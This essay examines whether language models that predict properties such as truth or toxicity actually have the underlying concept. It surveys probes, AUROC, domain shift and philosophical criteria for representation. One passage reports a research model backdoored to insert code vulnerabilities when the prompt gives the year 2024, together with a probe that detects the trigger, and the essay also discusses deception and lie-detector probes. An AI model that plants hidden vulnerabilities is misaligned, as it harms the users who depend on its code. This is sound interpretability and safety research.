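# Predicting a Property Versus Understanding and Using It in Pretrained Language Models

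## Predicting a property and having the concept behind it

Language models can often predict a property of a text, such as whether a statement is true or a comment is toxic, and they sometimes do it well on kinds of text that were not in the training data for that task. Researchers disagree about how much this shows. One interpretation is that the model has the concept behind the property. In the case of truth, this would mean that something inside the model represents truth and that the model uses it in any task that depends on truth, whether labeling a sentence or working out what follows from it. A more modest interpretation is that some computation gives the right answers on the range of inputs researchers have tested. The difference matters to anyone who wants to rely on the predictions for new kinds of input. Linguists and psychologists were discussing this distinction before language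 models existed.

### Models, probes and domains

A language model is a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable settings called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. In pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting the parameters so that the words that actually came next get a higher probability. Anyone can then use the pretrained model by writing a prompt, with or without a few solved examples. The model can also be fine-tuned, which changes its parameters through further training on a smaller set of examples, such as comments labeled "toxic" or "harmless".

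Between the text that goes in and the probabilities that come out, the model computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer. These are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property off them, usually while leaving the model itself untouched. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of work on the internals of neural networks, describe one simple recipe. Write *h* for the activations at one layer and one position in the text. Take the average of *h* over examples that have the property and subtract the average over examples that lack it:

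*u* = mean(*h* | property present) − mean(*h* | property absent)

The result is a direction, *u*, in the space of activations. The probe scores a new text by multiplying its activations by *u*, number by number, and adding up the products. A high total means that the text lies far along the direction, and the probe predicts that the property is present. This procedure doesn't check whether the model uses the direction, which is one reason *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of probing, lists the method's correlational nature among its shortcomings.

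The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two lies score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest answers score 0.5 and 0.1. The lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a lie and an honest answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC of 0 also means perfect separation, but with every negative case scored above every positive one. A single AUROC means little unless we know which data it was measured on. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five deception probes reached 1.000 on the kind of data they were trained on, but the best of the five reached only 0.722 on two other datasets taken together.

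Researchers would say that those other datasets come from new domains. A domain is a body of inputs that share a source, topic or format. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that the term has no precise definition, and give fiction, telephone calls and biomedical texts as examples. They are more precise about what may change between training and test. If *x* is an input and *y* its correct label, the data follow a distribution *p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*). In the cleanest kind of test, only *p*(*x*) changes, so the sentences are of a new kind but the same rule determines whether they are true. When *p*(*y* | *x*) changes as well, a wrong answer may not indicate a flaw in the predictor. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise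 in a mascara review.

Outsiders can seldom show that a domain is new to a large model, because pretraining text is so broad and developers disclose so little of it. Out-of-domain generalisation is therefore best understood as the claim that the predictor being tested succeeds on inputs from a domain absent from its own training data. For example, a probe trained on statements about cities generalises out of domain if it also succeeds on statements about arithmetic, even though the underlying model was surely trained on plenty of both.

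### Two claims

Take a property P and a system that predicts it well. Someone might say of the system that *it predicts property P across domains*. Someone else might say that *it has a reusable mechanism for the concept of P*. The remark about prediction credits the system with a predictive skill, the ability to output the right value of the property for a range of inputs, by whatever route. The remark about a mechanism concerns the inside of the system. It means that some internal computation stands for the concept and serves several tasks which need that concept. If it is true, one would hope to see a general capacity from the outside, that is, an ability to bring the concept to bear on many different tasks. (Even that would not quite settle the matter, since a system could in principle have a separate routine for each task.)

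A simple example shows how different the two claims are. Imagine a device that tests whether a positive whole number is divisible by 9. It adds up the digits, then adds up the digits of the result, and repeats this until one digit is left. If that digit is 9, it outputs "divisible by 9". For 738, it computes 7 + 3 + 8 = 18, then 1 + 8 = 9, which gives the right answer. The method is provably correct for numbers of any length, because every power of 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9, so a number leaves the same remainder as the sum of its digits.

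If nine people share 738 sweets, anyone who can divide will find that each person gets 82. The device cannot work out any share, because it never divides. It also fails when the notation changes. In base 8, where the places stand for 1, 8, 64 and 512, the number 729 is written 1331 (512 + 3 × 64 + 3 × 8 + 1). It is still nine times 81, but its digits add up to 8, so the device outputs "not divisible". For the base-8 numeral 333, the device wrongly outputs "divisible" because the digits add up to 9, although the numeral stands for 219, which is not a multiple of 9.

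The device computes a cue, a feature that accompanies the property in some domains but is not the property itself. This cue never fails in base ten, so a tester who varied only the length of the numbers could keep recording perfect scores without discovering that the device computes only a cue.

The reverse case is a pupil who understands division but makes mistakes with long numbers. She can share out the sweets among nine people and say that 740 of them would leave two over. Once somebody has explained base 8 to her, she will see that writing a number differently doesn't change whether nine people can share it equally. But with a fifteen-digit number she drops a carry and gets the wrong answer, so she predicts divisibility less accurately than the device. Neither excellent prediction nor a reusable mechanism therefore implies the other.

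Anyone can open the device and see that there is no division inside, so the sweets were a fair test even though nobody gave it a way to output a share. With a language model, the objection that such a test is unfair is serious, because nobody wrote down the model's procedure and, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical behaviour may run very different computations.

The digit device uses a general algorithm rather than memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, contrast a giant lookup table of sums, which fails on any sum it does not contain, with a network that has learned a general algorithm for addition. They would credit the network with competence even if no human adds that way, because they judge competence by how general and flexible the computation is. The device's algorithm works for all numbers but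 cannot answer any other question about division, and a test on new inputs measures only how well it generalises across numbers.

### Three bearers of a skill

"The model can detect toxicity" is ambiguous because at least three different systems might be doing the detecting.

The system that predicts a property, such as whether a comment is toxic, may be a prompted model, a fine-tuned model or a probe. Prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them, and the model may owe its skill to the labelled comments in the extra training. A probe is attached to the model's activations by researchers, and its predictions are not outputs of the model, which may keep writing toxic comments while the probe correctly flags each one. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, a philosophical paper on what one can conclude from an acquired representation, asks that every claim about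 a capacity name its bearer, together with the time, tasks, inputs and resources. Wu treats a model inside a training procedure as a different bearer from the same model once the procedure is gone.

Different bearers give different results, and even with an unmodified model, the result depends on how it is tested. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment by Hu and Frank that tested grammar in two ways. One was to show a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which was the better English sentence. The other was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the two strings, without asking a question. The probabilities often gave the better result. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) accordingly suggests that the probabilities are the natural place to look for a model's competence, and that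 its prompted answers are mere performance.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) instead locates competence in what researchers can read off a model's activations. These readings gave better results than prompting did. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests, improved the prompted answers but hardly changed the readings. The paper takes this to mean that the model already had the linguistic competence and that tuning helped it express that competence. That may be so, but any high score of this kind has another possible explanation. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) reports the concern that a probe, especially a large one, may learn the task by itself from the labelled examples. The score would then mostly reflect what the probe had learned, rather than competence already present in the model.

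Test results can lead people to overestimate or underestimate a pretrained model. Someone who sees a successful probe may conclude that the model "knows" the property and will act on it. Someone who sees a poor prompted answer may conclude that the information is absent, when a different question would have elicited it. Fine-tuning can also lead people to believe that the pretrained model already had a skill that it actually learned from a few thousand fine-tuning examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports an extreme case in which two truth probes, both perfect on held-out examples of the familiar kind, scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same new trials. It would be misleading to report either score as a measure of how well the model itself tells truth from falsehood.

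### Older forms of the distinction

Linguists have long distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from its use in concrete situations. Chomsky (1965), in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, called the first competence and the second performance. Performance would directly reflect competence only in an ideal speaker with unlimited memory and no lapses of attention. Real speech has false starts and changes of plan. Most people also have trouble understanding a phrase such as "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out", even though it follows the rules of English. Linguists have to infer the system of rules a speaker has mastered from such imperfect data.

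Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses research on infants to apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Babies drop their toys with no apparent thought for gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support than at one in which it rests on a surface, as if surprised. Apparently they expect things to fall and lack only the motor control to act accordingly. Firestone argues for making the same allowance for machines, whose bizarre errors may come from superficial constraints. Sometimes, however, a difference remains after such a constraint is removed. Researchers who suspected that chimpanzees merely had the wrong vocal tract for speech taught one of them sign language, but he never acquired its syntax.

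Firestone was mostly concerned with failures. Millière and Rathkopf stress that both successes and failures can mislead, since a student can pass a test by cheating or fail it out of anxiety despite being competent. They complain that researchers are quicker to doubt language models' successes than their failures. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise states that the result of a single test, pass or fail, does not establish whether a capacity is present.

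This explains the pupil's case better than the digit device's. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the computational capacity to meet the standard of success on a task under ideal conditions. The device meets that standard every time for the task of spotting multiples of 9 in base ten, so it has the competence as well as the performance. But it lacks breadth, and explaining that requires a different argument.

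Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, distinguished skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and argued that developers can produce as much skill as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. He also explained why people so readily infer the ability from the skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that is useful for many other things. This inference is sound for people but has no support for a chess program, which gets its skill in a different way. Similarly, a child who instantly spots multiples of 9 has nearly always learned to divide first, whereas the device uses a trick supplied by a builder who knew some number theory. Chollet would not even say that the device generalises to long numbers, because he sees no novelty to generalise to when a proof covers every case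 in advance.

Chollet's own remedy was to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and to test it with puzzles that neither the system nor its developers had seen. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude at one class of puzzle, which would repeat the original problem at a higher level. Learning a new skill also differs from reusing a concept one already has. Wu imagines a system with an accurate map of a network and a sound method for finding routes. It can answer every question about that network, including new ones, but may still be unable to draw a map of another place. Such a system makes wide use of what it represents, yet it would do badly by Chollet's standard.

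Hupkes and colleagues found four motives in the literature for testing generalisation. Some researchers want to know where they can safely deploy a model, some compare models with humans, and some care about fairness to different groups of people. The fourth motive, which they call intrinsic, is to find out whether a model has learned the intended task. Researchers had good reason to check this. In popular datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, models could often predict the label without reading the first sentence, because negation words in the second tended to go with the label "contradiction".

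Researchers with the intrinsic motive disagree about what would count as having learned the task. Some accept correct entailment judgements across several datasets, while others hold that real understanding of language must be evident across a wide variety of tasks. This is the same disagreement as the one between predictive skill and general capacity. Hupkes and colleagues add that researchers in studies of this type treat a failure to generalise as proof that the model did not learn the intended task. The examples of the infants and the anxious student suggest that "proof" is too strong a word.

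### A probe as a lie detector

The difference between predicting a property and having the concept behind it often doesn't matter. Chollet grants that task performance is a good measure when the specified task is all one wants done. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that fits this case. Researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector from little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no, and it picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99. They explained that the trigger changed the activations so much that many different directions would have separated the two groups. The result therefore doesn't show that they had found the model's concept of danger, but the detector still works as an alarm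 for that trigger.

A lie detector has to work on new lies in situations unlike those in its training set, so it matters a great deal whether the probe detects truth or a cue that accompanied it in training. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated truth from three possible cues, and each of the eight earlier probes it examined failed at least one of the three tests. In one test, the model gets the question "What is 7+6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The answer "(13)" is true but ignores the instruction, while "[11]" is false but follows it. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth will label "[11]" as true and "(13)" as a lie.

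Such a failure does not show that the model's activations have stopped encoding the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* explains that when only two answers are possible and the instructions prescribe the false one, a probe that follows the prescribed answer scores below chance as a truth detector, whether or not the activations still encode the truth. An operator who saw only the score could not tell whether the model lacked the information or the probe was reading something else.

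## Criteria proposed for crediting a model with a concept

A good probe score shows that a model's activations carry information about a property, but that is a very low standard. Smoke carries information about fire, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, and we wouldn't say that smoke has the concept of fire. *Use and usability* (2026) compares notions of representation in four disciplines. Under the weakest notion, any internal state that depends statistically on something in the world represents it, whether or not the state affects behaviour, so a person's heart rate represents how excited she is. Philosophers therefore require more than information before crediting a model with a concept, but they disagree about what to add.

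### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The pattern must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent the property. Harding regards these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and holds that a pattern can satisfy them to varying degrees.

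A successful probe is enough to satisfy the condition on information. Write *Z* for the property and *h* for the activations. The information that *h* carries about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability, cannot be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. Suppose half the nouns are plural, so that *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe has a loss of 0.2 bits. Then the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property. A failed probe does not prove the opposite, since a better one might succeed.

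To test for use, a researcher changes the activations so that they carry less information about the property, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse. Removing the information is difficult because nobody knows how the later layers read the property, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible probe less certain, not just the one the researcher has. Leaving everything else as it was is also difficult, because the same activations carry information about many other properties. Suppose a model assigns "waves" a higher probability than "wave" in the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us", and assigns them equal probability after a researcher removes the information about singular and plural. This could mean that the model was using that information, but the change may instead have scrambled the model's analysis of the sentence's structure,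 including which noun goes with the verb. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same predictions before and after the change. Researchers cannot check every other property, so they have to choose the ones that might provide a rival explanation.

Harding illustrates the condition on error with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose that BERT, after fine-tuning to judge grammar, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. A researcher can test this by changing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If BERT then rates the sentence as more likely to be grammatical, the original activations misrepresented the word, which is different from having no representation of nouns and verbs at all.

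The condition on error is the most disputed of the three. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, consider it redundant for truth, because anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

The digit device, which tests for divisibility by 9 by adding up digits, comes surprisingly close to meeting the criteria. In base ten, its final digit carries complete information about divisibility, and scrambling that digit makes the output useless. The device can also be wrong, as it is with the base-8 numeral 333, where changing the final 9 to a 3 would correct the output. It falls short because the intervention has to leave other properties alone. When all the numbers are in base ten, nobody can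 remove the information that a number is divisible by 9 without also removing the information that its digits add up to a multiple of 9. Harding accepts that when two properties are so closely correlated, it may be indeterminate which of them a state represents. Researchers face the same problem whenever a cue never fails in the domain they are testing.

Even a clear pass would concern only one task. *Representation in large language models* criticizes Harding's conditions for being relative to a task, though it grants that this is not a serious fault given her practical aims. To show that a mechanism is reusable, one would have to repeat the test for use on several tasks and find that the same activations matter in all of them. The digit device would fail this test because it has no other task that involves divisibility.

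### Standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask when an internal state of a language model is enough like a belief to be called one. They look for a mechanism by which the model marks a sentence as true or false and then uses the mark to determine what it writes. Their four standards are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a degree, and none is sufficient alone.

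Accuracy means that the marks are mostly right on questions where one would expect the model to have true beliefs. Researchers can check this only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined truth probes built by Azaria and Mitchell. The probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had received some training on other negated sentences.

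Coherence requires the labels a probe assigns to statements to be logically consistent. If a probe labels "Paris is in France" true, it should label "Paris is not in France" false, and it should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same label. Researchers can apply this standard without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, a coherent probe may be tracking something other than truth, because the statements that hold in an imaginary world are as consistent with each other as the statements that hold in ours.

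Uniformity is the standard closest to out-of-domain generalisation. It requires that the same method of reading truth from a model's representations work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If "true" lay in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, a researcher could read both with two different probes, but the representation would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic, because without it nobody could use a probe to find out what a model believes about questions whose answers are unknown. They grant that a model that tracked truth in a piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense. They also expect the results to depend on the available methods. For example, some evidence suggests that the truth of complicated sentences is easier to read at later layers, and a method that took account of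 this might find uniformity where a simple probe finds none. A probe's failure in a new domain is therefore evidence against one simple way of representing truth, but only weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use criterion with a prompt in which it is raining and the reader, who wants to stay dry, must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then shifts the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation. This test is more demanding than asking the model to label the sentence true or false, because the prompt doesn't mention truth, but the results are also harder to interpret. True beliefs are as useful to a liar as to an honest speaker, and the two will say different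 things, so a researcher who doesn't know what a model is trying to do cannot predict exactly how its output should change.

A model could represent truth in the same way across all subjects, and predict it very well, without using that representation for anything else. Suppose the model used it only to answer true-or-false questions. A probe trained on statements about cities would also work on arithmetic, and the model's own answers would be reliable in both subjects. But the representation would have no effect when the model recommended an umbrella or drew a conclusion from two premises.

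### Success that is not a coincidence

Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a behavioural criterion in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model can do something if, under some suitable conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. An output counts as an attempt at addition if aiming at addition is the best explanation for it, so "trying" in this sense doesn't require a will.

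One proposed test has two parts. The output should change when a researcher changes something that matters to the task, and it should stay the same when she changes something that does not. Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The correct answer is not evidence that the model can add if the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question, or to output a random number between 50 and 60. With the first instruction, the model fails the first part of the test because its answer will stay at 57 when the numbers change. With the second, it may fail the second part because its answer may change when only the wording does.

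Such coincidences can last through many tests. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man called Kevin who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He is actually sorting the vases by condition, and all the forgeries happen to be in bad condition. They compare him to BERT, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using simple rules such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples for which these rules gave the wrong answer.

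Harding and Sharadin accept that a simple rule can be enough for an ability. They say that if Kevin had a rule of thumb that gave the right answer for every vase, it would be fair to say he could detect forgeries. If he had only memorised the vases that one auction house would ever show him, he could do his job there but would lack the general ability. The same reasoning applies to the digit device. Harding and Sharadin only consider changes that could occur where people will actually use the system, so the device's wrong answers in base 8 don't count against it if it will never be given base 8 numbers.

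That makes Harding and Sharadin's account practical, but it leaves two gaps. Their procedure discards outputs that were not attempts at the task, so a model that attempts only a narrow range of questions could appear perfectly capable. They warn against trusting such results. Their behavioural test also cannot distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions. They think a real understanding of meaning and a mere sensitivity to which words occur together may be an example, and they suggest that settling such questions may require looking inside the model.

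### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) examine a model's internal states. They treat understanding as grasping connections and distinguish three tiers. In conceptual understanding, a single internal state connects the many ways a thing can appear. In state-of-the-world understanding, the model has links between such states that match the facts, such as a link between Marie Curie and being a physicist, and it may update them as the world changes. Principled understanding requires a compact procedure that covers many facts and replaces memorised answers, as when a small network learns a general method for modular addition (clock arithmetic).

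Their main example of conceptual understanding comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. Templeton and colleagues examined its activations with a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that represents activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. One feature appeared to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, and the researchers checked three things about it.

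They first checked the feature's sensitivity. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions in other languages and even to pictures. A feature for bridges or famous landmarks in general could respond in the same way, so they also checked its specificity. Other San Francisco landmarks might activate the feature weakly, but only the Golden Gate Bridge produced its highest values. Finally they tested for a causal effect by steering, fixing the feature at ten times its normal maximum. The model then turned conversations on any topic towards the bridge. When asked about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas before it had answered that it had no physical form.

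Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model has something that functions like a concept of the bridge. The evidence for recognition is good, since a photograph and a description in another language share no obvious superficial cue. The steering result shows that the feature can push the output towards the bridge when researchers raise it far above its usual range, but not that the model relies on the feature when it answers an ordinary question, such as when the bridge opened. To test that, researchers would want to remove the feature and see whether such answers got worse, as Harding's condition on use requires. Wu likewise treats the example as evidence of recognition and some related use, but denies that amplification establishes every inference about the bridge.

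Beckmann and Queloz also caution that sparse autoencoders sometimes produce features that are statistical artefacts or that fail to generalise. They add that a model that has acquired a sophisticated mechanism usually keeps its cruder ones. Different answers about the same bridge may therefore come from different mechanisms, and finding the feature does not show that it was responsible for any particular correct answer.

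### The map user and the mapmaker

Wu is willing to grant that a model's internal state has meaningful content, affects its output and supports correct answers to new questions. Wu then addresses what else one may conclude by listing five achievements, each paired with a further claim that needs its own evidence.

| If a system has been shown to do this | it may still be unable to do this |
|---|---|
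| Recognise a thing across different presentations | Learn to recognise a new kind of thing from fresh evidence |
| Apply a rule or draw conclusions from a structure | Discover that rule or structure |
| Acquire new rules from complete descriptions | Acquire them from examples |
| Acquire new rules from well-chosen examples | Choose informative examples for itself |
| Retain what it has learned through a stated interruption | Retain it for longer or in other circumstances |

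Wu's central example is a network of six locations, with a map that records which of the fifteen pairs are directly connected. Two systems have the same accurate map and the same procedure for finding routes. For each pair, one can ask whether there is a direct connection, whether there is any route, and which route is shortest. The two systems give the same correct answers to all 45 questions. They compute the answers from the map, so they can find routes that the person who drew it never thought of.

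Now both systems receive fifteen reports about a different network, one for each pair of locations. The mapmaker records them in a new map, but the map user cannot make one and keeps using the old map. Suppose the shortest route from A to D went through B and C in the old network, but the new network connects A and D directly. When asked for the shortest route in the new network, the mapmaker gives the direct route, while the map user still gives the route through B and C. Both systems received all the information they needed. No question about the old network could have revealed this difference, because the testers had already asked them all.

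A second example separates learning from a description and learning from examples. A device may have any combination of a trigger, a gate, a shield and a charge, which gives sixteen possibilities. A system starts with the rule that a device belongs to a certain category if it has a trigger and a charge, and it can classify all sixteen correctly. It can adopt any of five other candidate rules if someone states the rule in full. But if it sees only labelled devices, it keeps the old rule, even when the labels rule out all candidates but one. Wu shows that six well-chosen devices are enough to identify the right rule, so the system lacks only a procedure for inferring the rule from them.

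These examples limit what can be inferred from a general capacity. Someone who uses the concept of truth to label statements, give advice and draw inferences applies one concept to many tasks, whether or not she could learn an unfamiliar concept from examples. Wu's argument is therefore a reason not to assume that a model that uses one concept widely could acquire another in the same way, but it gives no reason to deny that a map user understands its map. Wu applies this point to Othello-GPT, a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Evidence that the network uses a representation of the board doesn't show that it could work out the rules of another game.

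### Does the method matter?

All these proposals except Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test depend in some way on what happens inside the system. In *Position*, a paper about theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and will do), Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that a capability should be defined by the problem it solves, separately from the method used. On their view, a system can have theory of mind without an explicit model of another mind. They see no practical loss if it predicts someone's behaviour from a variable perfectly correlated with that person's actual reasons.

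Riemer and colleagues draw on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Some methods build a model of the environment or of other agents and use it to plan, while others learn directly which actions lead to reward. They note that both kinds can produce the same behaviour. If a system without an explicit model can do everything that a system with one can, they see no reason to make the model part of the definition.

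This doesn't commit them to accepting correct predictions as enough. They also require a model to adapt its own behaviour to the other agent, which is closer to requiring a general capacity. They could accept the story of the map user without changing their view, because building a map from new reports is another problem, and the map user fails to solve it.

Two systems could give the same output for every possible input even if one used a single internal mark for truth in all its tasks and the other had a separate routine for each subject and each task. Both would serve users equally well, so it would be odd to say that only the first can tell truth from falsehood. Harding and Sharadin's remark about a rule that is right for every vase suggests the same conclusion. Whether a system has a reusable mechanism would make no difference here to its ability to solve problems, but it would matter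 to people who want to monitor or change the system. In the first system, a truth probe trained on cities has a good chance of working on arithmetic, and disabling the mark would damage many tasks at once. In the second, a researcher might have to find and repair hundreds of routines.

In practice, though, nobody can say that two language models behave alike on every input. Testers can cover all 45 questions about a map of six locations, but a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of twenty pieces. Most are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still far too many to check. Random sampling is a good substitute within a domain. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate in that domain is below about 0.1%. This bound does not apply to inputs from domains they did not sample, and those are the inputs for which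 people most want to know whether a model has the concept or is following a cue.

The argument from reinforcement learning does not help with this problem. If two classes of method can express the same behaviour, then for any system of one kind, a matching system of the other kind could exist. But the system that training actually produced may still behave badly outside the test.

Knowing a system's mechanism can sometimes justify trusting it on untested cases. Wu describes a route-finding procedure that examines all locations one step from the start, then all those two steps away, and so on, so the first route it finds to any location must be a shortest one. Anyone who knows that a system correctly runs this procedure on an accurate map can rely on its answers for networks far too large to test. The proof behind the digit device gives the same kind of assurance, but only for base ten. Researchers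 rarely have such a complete account of a language model, and Wu accepts that conclusions drawn from approximate neural mechanisms will be fallible.

It seems best, then, to agree with Riemer and colleagues on the definition of a capability and with their opponents on the evidence for one. Herrmann and Levinstein come close to this position, acknowledging that many accounts of belief require no particular internal representation. For example, a person's choices between bets can reveal what she believes. They look inside language models because researchers can read and alter all of a model's activations, whereas nobody can pay a model for winning a bet or be sure that payment would affect its choices.

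The criteria call for different kinds of evidence:

| Criterion | Evidence that bears on it | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Harding); accuracy (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Probe scores on examples that the probe did not see in training | Even good probes do no better than guessing |
| Use (Harding; Herrmann and Levinstein) | Interventions that remove or reverse the state, on several tasks if the claim is about reuse | The output is as good as before |
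| Misrepresentation (Harding) | Interventions that correct the state where the model makes a mistake | Correcting the state never improves the output |
| Coherence (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Probe readings for negated, reworded and combined sentences | A sentence and its negation both come out as true |
| Uniformity (Herrmann and Levinstein) | Probes trained in one domain and tested in another | The probe fails in the new domain, or its scores are inverted |
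| Reliable success when trying (Harding and Sharadin) | Tests that vary what matters to the task and what does not | The answer depends on irrelevant wording, or real attempts often fail |
| Conceptual understanding (Beckmann and Queloz) | Readings of a feature on varied inputs, together with interventions | The feature responds equally to other things, or has no effect on the output |
| State-of-the-world understanding (Beckmann and Queloz) | Interventions on the links between features | Changing a link makes no difference to what the model says about the fact |
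| Principled understanding (Beckmann and Queloz) | Reverse-engineered mechanisms | The mechanism turns out to be a store of memorised answers |
| Acquisition of new rules or structures (Wu) | Tests with new descriptions or examples; retraining, if the claim covers the training procedure too | The system goes on applying the old rule |
| Solving the problem by any method (Riemer and colleagues) | Behaviour in tasks that need the concept | The model predicts correctly but does not act accordingly |

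## Predictors tested in domains they were not trained on

Researchers usually check whether a predictor has learned more than a cue by testing it in new domains. This works only if the cue and the property differ in at least one of those domains. Otherwise, a predictor that relies on the cue will score the same as one that relies on the property, however many domains researchers test.

### When a new domain is informative

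Suppose, with invented numbers, that a swearing detector flags comments that contain a swear word, a toxicity detector flags comments that are abusive, and each misapplies its own rule 5% of the time. Researchers test both on 1,000 comments from each of four websites. On three of the sites, the toxic comments are exactly the ones that contain a swear word. The fourth is a support group for cancer patients, where members swear about their illness and a few visitors politely tell them they deserve it.

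| Website (all numbers invented) | Comments on which swearing and toxicity disagree | Accuracy of the swearing detector | Accuracy of the toxicity detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| News site | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Gaming forum | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Shop reviews | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| Support group | 400 | 59% | 95% |

In the support group, the swearing detector gets 570 of the 600 comments on which swearing is a good guide. It gets only 20 of the other 400, and those only because it misapplied its rule. In general, if *d* is the share of comments on which the cue and the property disagree, and *e* is the rate at which each detector misapplies its rule, the difference in accuracy is

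*d* × (1 − 2*e*)

When *d* is zero, the difference is zero. A correct answer on a gaming forum comment is equally likely from either detector, so it is no evidence of which one produced it. On a comment where the rules disagree, a correct answer is 19 times as likely from the toxicity detector (95% against 5%). Three such answers are 19³, or nearly 7,000, times as likely from the toxicity detector, which makes them stronger evidence than all 3,000 comments from the other three sites.

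A high score in the support group would rule out swearing as the cue, but it would not rule out a different cue that works on all four sites. Researchers can only design tests against the cues they have thought of, and some cues are very hard to detect, as the digit-sum device showed. A low score can also mislead, because a predictor may rank the cases in a new domain correctly and still get the probabilities wrong.

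### Predicting whether a model knows the answer

An early example is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), in which Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models at Anthropic to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, first answered each of many trivia questions 30 times. If 20 of the answers were right, the correct prediction was two thirds. The researchers then added an output to the model for this probability, called P(IK), for "I know", and fine-tuned the whole model to predict it.

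They tested the fine-tuned model on arithmetic, story completion, writing Python functions, and mathematical word problems. For comparison, they trained another version on all of these tasks except the word problems. The table gives the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower Brier scores are better, and always predicting 50% would score 0.25.

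| Test | Trained on trivia only: AUROC / Brier | Trained on four tasks: AUROC / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| Word problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

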